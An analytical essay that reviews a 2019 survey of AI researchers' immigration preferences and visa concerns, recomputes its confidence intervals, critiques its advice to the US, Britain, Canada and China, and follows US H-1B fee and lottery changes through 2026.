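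The publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,200 academic and corporate researchers in 113 countries in 2025, according to *Elsevier's global survey of 3,000 researchers reveals less than half have time* (2025). In the United States, 40% would consider moving abroad within two or three years, up from 24% in 2022, before the change of government. In China the share fell from 35% to 13%, which fits the rising proportion of Chinese-educated AI researchers who work in China. Among all researchers considering a move, 49% gave funding as a key reason. They also cited work–life balance and political factors, according to Academica's *Research pressures rising as time, funding decline*.

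Canada (27%), Germany (26%) and the United States (26%) were almost equally popular among would-be movers in Elsevier's survey, whereas the United States was far ahead in 2019. This comparison may overstate the decline, because Elsevier's survey covered all fields, not just AI, and because the 26% may be a share of all would-be movers, including Americans, who could hardly name their own country as a destination.

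There are some signs that people are acting on these intentions. Scientists in the United States sent 32% more applications for jobs abroad in the first three months of 2025 than a year earlier, according to a Nature analysis cited by AAU, an association of American research universities. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, 13% said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries, according to the health news site STAT, cited by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). The share of scientists who left is probably much smaller, because a laboratory that lost one of its 15 people would count toward the 13%.

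## Visa problems by country and the policy conclusions

Of the respondents working in the United States, 69% said visa and immigration problems were a serious obstacle to high-quality AI research there. The share was much lower in every other country for which Zwetsloot and colleagues give a figure. The intervals in the table are approximate and are based on the number of respondents living in each country.

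| Country of work | Called visa problems serious | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 69% | 63–75% |
| United Kingdom | 44% | 31–57% |
| Canada | 29% | 10–48% |
| China | 16% | 0–32% |
| Switzerland, Germany, France | 10–18% | – |

The Canadian figure represents about six people and the Chinese figure about three. The usual formula for a confidence interval is unreliable for such small groups. Its range for China includes 0%, which can't be the true share if anyone there ticked the box. The Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples, is 6% to 37% for China.

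The margin of error for the gap between two countries is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. The gap between the United States and the United Kingdom is 25 points, plus or minus 15, so the American lead is statistically significant, though it could be as small as 10 points. The larger American leads over Canada and China are also significant. Britain's lead over China is only narrowly significant, at 28 points, plus or minus 21. The gaps between Britain and Canada and between Canada and China could easily be due to chance.

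The gaps between countries may be slightly understated. The analysis plan calls for replacing missing answers with the overall average, and if the team did that here, it pulled every country's figure toward that average.

A bigger limitation is that neither publication gives results for the other six obstacles on the list, so readers can't tell whether respondents in the United States worried more about government funding, for example, than about visa problems. Yet in the report's summary, Zwetsloot and colleagues call legal barriers "the biggest obstacle" to recruiting foreign talent for countries like the United States. They had some of the data needed to check this, at least for research, but did not publish it.

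### A judgement about the country

The question asked about research in the country where the respondent worked, and many people with no visa problems of their own ticked the box. In the United States, 69% of respondents ticked it, or about 144 people, but only 108 respondents there were imputed to be noncitizens. Even if all 108 ticked it, at least 36 of the other 101 did too, and most of those 101 were probably American.

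In the survey, each respondent judged only one country, and many respondents were not migrants. An article that CSET reposted on its website wrongly says that respondents ranked a list of countries by how uncertain their visa policies seemed, and that migrant researchers consider the United States and the United Kingdom the "most volatile countries to move to". The article also attributes the results to the Trump presidency and Brexit. That may be right, but the survey took place once, in 2019, and did not ask about causes.

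### The advice to each country

The case for recruiting foreign researchers at all comes from other studies. In the conference paper, Zwetsloot and colleagues cite research on US states between 1940 and 2000 that found each percentage-point rise in immigrant graduates' share of the population was associated with 9 to 18% more patents per person. They also cite a finding that 66% of the 50 "most promising" American AI start-ups had at least one first-generation immigrant founder.

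Zwetsloot and colleagues base their recommendations for each country on how many respondents living elsewhere might move there and how many residents call visas a serious problem.

- **United States.** Interest is high (58%) and so is concern about visas, so the country should lower its legal barriers. The report quotes Ian Goodfellow, then a researcher at Google Brain, who called visa restrictions "one of the largest bottlenecks to our collective research productivity".
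- **United Kingdom and Canada.** Interest is lower (35% and 28%), and concern is lower but still considerable. These countries should reduce barriers and also make themselves more attractive.
- **China.** Few people are interested (10%) and few residents complain about visas. Easier visas would therefore achieve little unless China also became more appealing professionally, culturally and politically.

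The American case is the most convincing, since both of its survey results are clear and practitioners had been complaining for years. But the survey did not measure how many researchers the barriers keep out or drive away, so it does not establish whether lowering them would bring in many more. Most of the Chinese-educated researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions six years later, so the barriers had not driven most of them out.

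Respondents assessed the visa rules of the country where they lived, so everyone who judged a country's rules had either managed to get in or never needed to. An Iranian researcher who had failed to get an American visa and settled in Toronto, for example, would have judged Canada's system, not the American one. This leaves out the people best placed to describe the barriers, and it could hide serious problems in a country that admits very few foreigners.

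Zwetsloot and colleagues concede that researchers may see visas as less of a problem in countries with less demand for AI talent, and so less need for immigrants. They reply in the conference paper that European governments think they need more AI talent. The survey's sample offers a better test. In Switzerland, 17 of the 22 respondents were imputed to be noncitizens, a higher proportion than in the United States (108 of 209), yet at most 18% called visas a serious problem. A lack of foreigners therefore cannot explain the low Swiss figure, though free movement between Switzerland and the European Union probably explains part of it.

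Low demand for visas is still a plausible explanation for the small number of complaints in China. Hardly any of the leading researchers working there come from other countries, so Chinese laboratories may seldom find out how hard it is to get a visa for a foreign researcher. The fact that three of 21 residents complained is therefore weak evidence that the visa system works well.

The advice to Britain and Canada has a different weakness. It uses the share of nonresidents who might move to a country to judge whether that country is attractive enough, but a small country needs fewer people. In the sample, 22 respondents lived in Canada and another 114 might have moved there. If one in five of those 114 had come, the Canadian group would have doubled. Canada may have lacked jobs or visas for these people rather than appeal. The report's summary is closer to this view than its conclusion is,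 because it describes the main obstacle as legal in the United States and, "to a lesser extent," in Britain and Canada.

None of the advice goes into detail about reform. "Visa and immigration problems" could mean a refused student visa, a lost place in the H-1B lottery, years of waiting for permanent residence, or a spouse who isn't allowed to work. Each would need a different change in the law. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest future research on which problems worry researchers most.

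### Mobility and the governance of AI

In the conference paper, Zwetsloot and colleagues argue that researchers' immigration preferences will also affect their bargaining power and employers' incentives on ethics and governance. They also think policies for attracting talent could influence how governments approach the safe use of AI.

They don't explain how this would work, but easier immigration could give researchers more influence over what their employers build. Suppose a researcher objects to a military contract that her company wants to sign. If she is hard to replace and could take a job in another country next month, her managers have a reason to listen. But if her right to stay in the country depends on a visa that the company sponsors, she may keep quiet because resigning could mean losing her home as well as her job.

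Researchers who find a country's AI rules too strict could also leave for one with looser rules, and governments might weaken their rules to keep these researchers.

The survey is only a starting point for this argument. Most respondents were open to moving, and two-thirds said a destination's political climate mattered, although that option did not mention AI policy. Testing the argument would require comparing researchers on employer-sponsored visas with citizens doing similar work to see whether the visa holders were less willing to challenge their employers, and neither immigration publication does this.

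### The United States since 2025

The US government has done roughly the opposite of what the report recommended. In September 2025, President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas by proclamation. Employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 until then (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*). Each year the programme offers 65,000 visas, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees.

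The fee did not apply to foreigners already in the United States on student visas, who receive a large share of new H-1Bs. Google could therefore hire a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford without paying it. The fee was aimed at hiring from abroad, and many of the survey's 134 potential movers would have had to come that way. Raymond reports that few employers have paid it.

On 8 June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, holding that it was a tax Congress had never authorised (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). On 24 July, a federal appeals court in Boston refused to suspend the ruling while the government appealed. Trump still renewed the fee in September, and the proclamation now runs until 21 September 2027 (Sen, *Trump renews $100,000 H-1B fee for another year, targets layoffs*, 2026).

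Meanwhile, in August 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed another fee of $103,265 for every petition that counts toward the annual limit. The department says the fee would recover part of the cost of running the legal immigration system, including work by the Justice, State and Labor departments. It cites a different legal basis for this fee, a statute that allows it to charge for such costs. If employers still filled all 85,000 places, the fee would raise about $8.8 billion a year.

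The proposal could matter more for AI researchers than the 2025 fee, because companies would also have to pay to hire graduates of American universities who are already in the country. Universities and non-profit research institutes would largely avoid the charge, since their H-1B petitions do not count toward the limit. The cost would therefore fall on industry, and might push some foreign graduates toward academic jobs or out of the country.

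In mid-October 2026, the Congressional Research Service described the 2025 fee as temporarily blocked and the $103,265 fee as still a proposal, according to IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026). Both descriptions still appear to be accurate as of December 2026.

In February 2026, the government replaced the random H-1B lottery with a weighted one that favours better-paid and more skilled applicants. In March, the Labor Department proposed raising the minimum pay for entry-level H-1B workers from about the 17th percentile of local wages for comparable work to the 34th. The department estimates this would cost employers $1.46 billion in the first year.

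### The arguments over restriction

The administration argues that employers have abused the programme. In his proclamation, Trump described it as "deliberately exploited to replace, rather than supplement, American workers" with cheaper and less skilled labour. The administration gave the same reasons, protecting American jobs and wages, when it renewed the proclamation in 2026.

The 2019 survey doesn't show whether this is true, because it asked researchers what hinders research, not what happens to the wages of American programmers. Both sides could be right if visas are too hard to get for leading researchers and too easy for companies that want cheap staff. In that case the weighted lottery makes some sense, because it may improve the odds of a highly paid researcher at an AI company.

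Even a flat fee adds proportionally less to the cost of the best-paid jobs. Spread over a three-year visa, $100,000 adds about 42% to the cost of employing someone on $80,000 a year, but only 8% for someone on $400,000. A large AI company might well pay the fee for a researcher it badly wanted, but a start-up hiring its third employee might not be able to.

Critics reply that the restrictions drive away people the country needs. In *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, a commentary published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Anderson (2026) objects that the administration renewed a fee the courts had blocked and added further limits on hiring skilled foreigners. In *US is losing immigrant tech talent due to H-1B visa uncertainty*, Bhattacharya (2026) reports that technology workers are finding well-paid jobs in countries with more stable immigration laws. If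 so, uncertainty may deter researchers even when a court blocks a fee, because someone deciding where to work cannot know what the rules will be in two years.

There is little data on AI researchers that could settle the dispute. The Congressional Research Service found a steep decline in H-1B applications from major technology companies, but those companies also hire many ordinary software engineers. The fee, the new lottery and weaker hiring could each have contributed to the decline.

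Since 2020, the US government has justified some limits on Chinese students on security grounds, arguing that certain graduate students could pass sensitive technology to the Chinese military. A survey of researchers' preferences cannot assess that risk either. The loss of researchers is easier to see, though hard to measure. In a study for Carnegie, Stan, Ma and Yang list tighter American visa rules, especially for Chinese graduate students in science, and job openings in China's AI industry among the reasons more Chinese researchers stay at home. The study's career histories don't show how much each contributed.

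The same study found that, over three years, the share of people with Chinese first degrees grew by four percentage points among AI researchers working in the United States and by eleven points among all authors in the study. So the United States was still recruiting from China, but not in proportion to the growth of Chinese talent.

### Britain, Canada and China

Canada had adopted part of the report's advice before the report came out. Attracting and keeping leading AI researchers was one of four core aims of its 2017 national AI strategy, and Zwetsloot and colleagues credit the strategy with bringing well-known researchers to Canadian universities. If the AI Index is right that more AI researchers and developers left Canada than arrived in 2025, the strategy did not secure a lasting advantage. The index doesn't show how many would have left without it.

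Britain announced a points-based immigration system in 2020, which its government hoped would attract more highly skilled workers. The survey cannot be used to judge that system because respondents in the United Kingdom answered in autumn 2019, when citizens of other EU countries could still move there freely and nobody knew on what terms Brexit would end that right. The 44% who called visas a serious problem may have been describing their fears as much as their experience.

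Over the past two years, China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants to foreigners, according to The Straits Times, but the newspaper's headline describes the country as struggling to recruit them. This is consistent with the report's view that easier visas were the less promising route. The report did not rule out research grants, but China's experience suggests that they are not enough either.

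It is too early to call the policy a failure, however. Only about one in 20 of the NeurIPS authors working in China in 2025 had a first degree from another country, but the data cover only papers written in the first half of that year or earlier, so they would not include a researcher who moved to Shanghai in 2026.

Six years after the survey, China had overtaken the United States in this group without needing many foreigners, because its universities produced more of the conference's authors and more of those authors stayed. Employers are working to keep them, and Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving their engineers shares. The report's advice to China was mostly about attracting people from abroad, with little about keeping graduates at home. In the conference paper, Zwetsloot and colleagues mentioned training more domestic talent but said this would probably take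 years to have an effect, which made recruiting from abroad more urgent.
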